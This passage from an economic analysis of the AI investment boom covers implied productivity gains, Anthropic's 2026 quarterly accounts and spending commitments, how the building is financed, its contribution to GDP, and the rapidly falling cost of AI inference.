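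The jumps in this model come from outside it, as technical progress does in Nordhaus's. Investment responds to the jumps but doesn't cause them, so we can't use the model to test whether the loop accelerates. The model also simply adds the AI sector's output to that of other sectors. If those sectors contain weak links, a second or third jump would be worth less than the table indicates.

### Could the investors be wrong?

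The figure of 2.7 measures managers' beliefs, assuming they expect at least to break even. Wachter and Wachter discuss two reasons those beliefs might be wrong. One is a bubble like the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built networks that few customers used. The other is a race in which each company invests as if it will win most of the market, though only one can.

To allow for a race with only one survivor, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company separately, as if it were that survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. These results are inconclusive because the method treats a company's move into a new market as a belief that AI has become more productive. Oracle's figure is high mainly because it spent only $5 billion in 2022 and is now entering a business its rivals were already in.

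Wachter and Wachter write that the AI boom shows up in investment data but not yet in productivity data. If the productivity gains never arrive, they expect "the largest misallocation of capital in history". They also point to American railways, whose owners eventually abandoned about 63% of the track, but only decades after the construction boom, by which time income per person had nearly tripled. Railways are a favourable comparison, though, because track laid in 1880 could still carry trains in 1910, whereas a data centre that waits ten years for customers will need several new sets of chips.

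### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in an amended filing for its planned share sale. Nolan (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | +$974 million | −$567 million |
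| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue has grown about 12-fold from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The operating loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, and without them Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion is an even worse measure of how the business is doing, because most of it reflects a rise in the value of the company's convertible notes.

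The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and the charitable charges. Multiplying it by revenue gives an adjusted profit of about $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $2.5 billion in the third. An extra $5.4 billion of revenue therefore brought in only about $0.3 billion of extra profit, or roughly 6 cents per extra dollar, compared with an average of 15 cents. (Because the published margins are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 9 cents.)

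This figure is about the closest measure in public accounts of the return on the next unit of AI capital, and it is well below the average return. Anthropic mainly blames computing power bought on short contracts, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals. If so, the extra profit per dollar should recover as cheaper capacity arrives. The figure also counts research on future models as a cost, although those models will bring in revenue later.

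To get cheaper capacity, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. If Anthropic spread the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue equals $68 billion a year. The company therefore needs to keep growing, though it could grow far more slowly than it has been, and its large fixed payments would make a fall in demand much more dangerous.

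Anthropic's spending on computing has grown more slowly than its recent revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, almost 60% of revenue. That spending has been growing about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has been growing about threefold.

### How much of the investment pays for itself?

Wachter and Wachter's assumptions can be used to estimate how much of the building boom AI capital could finance from its own earnings. If we start with a stock of $620 billion in 2022, add each year's spending and subtract 25% depreciation, the stock reaches about $900 billion at the end of 2025. At 40 cents per dollar of capital, it would earn about $360 billion in 2026.

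The five companies expect to spend more than twice that. Even if their capital earned the full return investors require and they reinvested all of it, they would need about $395 billion from their other businesses or from outside investors. The capital would have to earn about 84 cents per dollar to finance 2026's spending by itself.

If AI capital earns 40 cents a year on each dollar and loses 25 cents of its value, its own earnings can make the stock grow by at most 15% a year. In 2026 the stock is growing by about 59%. Most of that growth therefore comes from investors' expectations of future earnings, and only a minority from reinvested earnings. Computing power is growing faster than the dollar value of the stock, because each dollar buys more of it every year.

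Even the $360 billion assumes that the capital is earning its required return. Anthropic pays for computing at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, which would cover about a ninth of it. OpenAI and many other customers pay for computing too, and the five companies use some of the capital to run their own search engines, advertising and shops. Without separate accounts for AI, outsiders can't tell how close the total comes to $360 billion.

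Until recently, the five companies could pay for all their capital spending with the cash their businesses generated. In an analysis reported by The Decoder, Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this happened in the second quarter. If both trends continued for two more years, capital spending would be almost twice operating cash flow.

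Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 30% to $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, but The Next Web reports that only $1.2 billion was left after capital spending, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. FactSet (2026) also lists large leases among the ways the five companies are paying for construction.

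Suppliers and customers also provide some of the money. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, buys equipment partly on credit from manufacturers, chiefly Nvidia, and that credit grew 12.5-fold in 2025. Some of Oracle's customers pay for chips in advance or supply their own. These arrangements spread the risk through the industry. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, Nvidia could lose both future sales and money it was owed for past ones.

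This doesn't mean the money is about to run out. The five companies are still very profitable, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In a study of Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power for leading AI companies. But unlike a loop that paid for itself, this one depends on outside finance, so it would slow sharply if investors lost confidence, even if AI kept improving.

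### Does the spending raise GDP?

A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 0.44 percentage points. Without AI, business investment in equipment would have fallen.

But imported equipment doesn't add to GDP. If Amazon buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract. About two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, and most of the rest is buildings and power supply. The table shows what difference imports could make if the 0.44 points don't already exclude them. The second column uses the $374 billion rise in spending forecast for 2026, about 1.2% of GDP.

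| Fraction of computing equipment imported | Contribution in 2025, percentage points | Contribution in 2026, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Half | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.4 |

These figures are still upper limits for 2026, because the companies build some of their data centres abroad. Spending also has to keep rising to add to growth. If the five companies spent $755 billion again in 2027, the contribution to growth would be zero, even though they were still building at a record pace.

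### What do customers get for their money?

The lasting return depends on what people do with AI once the data centres are running. Customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in one quarter, so they presumably expect to gain at least that much. But many are still experimenting, and a company may spend a year or two paying for AI before it finds out whether it was worth the money.

The gains can also arrive late. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year for two years on AI subscriptions, training and reorganisation, and then saves $500,000 a year after costs. Its productivity falls at first, and it gets its money back only in the sixth year. An economist who studied the firm in the second year would correctly conclude that AI had made it less productive so far, but that finding would be a poor guide to the eventual return. Believers in AI can always say that the gains are still coming, so their argument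 is weak unless they set a date by which the gains should appear.

Estimates of the eventual gain differ widely. Wachter and Wachter cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, which he based on the tasks AI could do and the likely savings on each. The 5% addition to GDP that investment implies is several times as large and arrives sooner, although the two measures aren't quite the same, since the 5% includes the effect of having more capital. Investors could know about uses that the task studies missed, or they could be too optimistic.

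Direct tests suggest that the best systems still need help with ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of capabilities. A model that falls short can still save time, but somebody has to check its work, and that person's wages reduce the return.

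AI companies might be expected to benefit most from using AI. Epoch AI estimated in May that Anthropic earned about $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other large technology company, and suggested that their own use of AI might be part of the reason. But revenue per employee is a poor measure of productivity in this industry, because an AI company that spends more than half of its revenue on computing is using that computing in place of many employees it would otherwise need.

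### Thirteen times cheaper every year

Customers benefit from falling prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level science test. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match it for 0.04 cents a question.

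Someone who would have paid 30 cents for an answer now keeps nearly all of that money. This gain is part of the economy's return on AI capital but doesn't appear in any AI company's revenue, so customers could benefit greatly even if the owners of that capital do badly.

However, most customers don't get a 13-fold price cut every year, because they don't keep buying the same performance. In *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the average list price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and didn't fall at all in the last six months of that period. This is compatible with Roodman's result because Roodman follows the cheapest model that can do a fixed job, while Zhu averages over all models on the market, including expensive new ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the cost of a given performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year,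 while the cost of running the most advanced models has risen.

Zhu also finds no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a *completed task*, since newer models may use many more tokens to finish one. His data on this are thin, because all the token counts come from one measurement in summer 2026, so they don't contradict Roodman's result. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article points out that the full cost of a piece of work also includes failed attempts and the time of the person who approves it. Those costs probably fall much more slowly.

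Investors covering AI companies' losses could explain part of the fall in prices, but not much of it. Prices fell thirteen-fold a year for three years, or about 2,200-fold in total. If companies had gone from charging the full cost to charging half of it, that would account for only a factor of two.

How cheaper AI affects chip owners depends on whether the savings come from better software or better chips. Suppose a chip does 1,000 tasks a day at $1 each, and better software then lets it do 10,000 at 10 cents each. If customers buy ten times as many tasks, the chip earns as much as before. If they buy only three times as many, revenue falls by 70%. So better software doesn't necessarily make old chips worthless, but better chips do reduce their value. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.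 New chips are improving in ways that matter for agents, such as memory, so an old chip may lose value faster than a comparison of computing speeds suggests.

Trained models lose value much faster than chips. A 13-fold yearly fall in price equals a continuous rate of decline of 256% a year. If investors want a 15% annual return, a model that cost $1 billion to train must initially earn about $2.7 billion a year above its running costs. If the amount of work sold stays constant while the price falls at that rate, half of the model's lifetime earnings come in little more than three months.

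AI companies avoid most of this loss by replacing their models. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 5% of second-quarter revenue. A company that kept selling the same performance at the market price would have lost nearly half of its revenue. Much of AI companies' research spending is therefore closer to replacement than to expansion. If one of them stopped training new models, its profits would jump, but within a year its competitors could offer the same performance for a thirteenth of the price.
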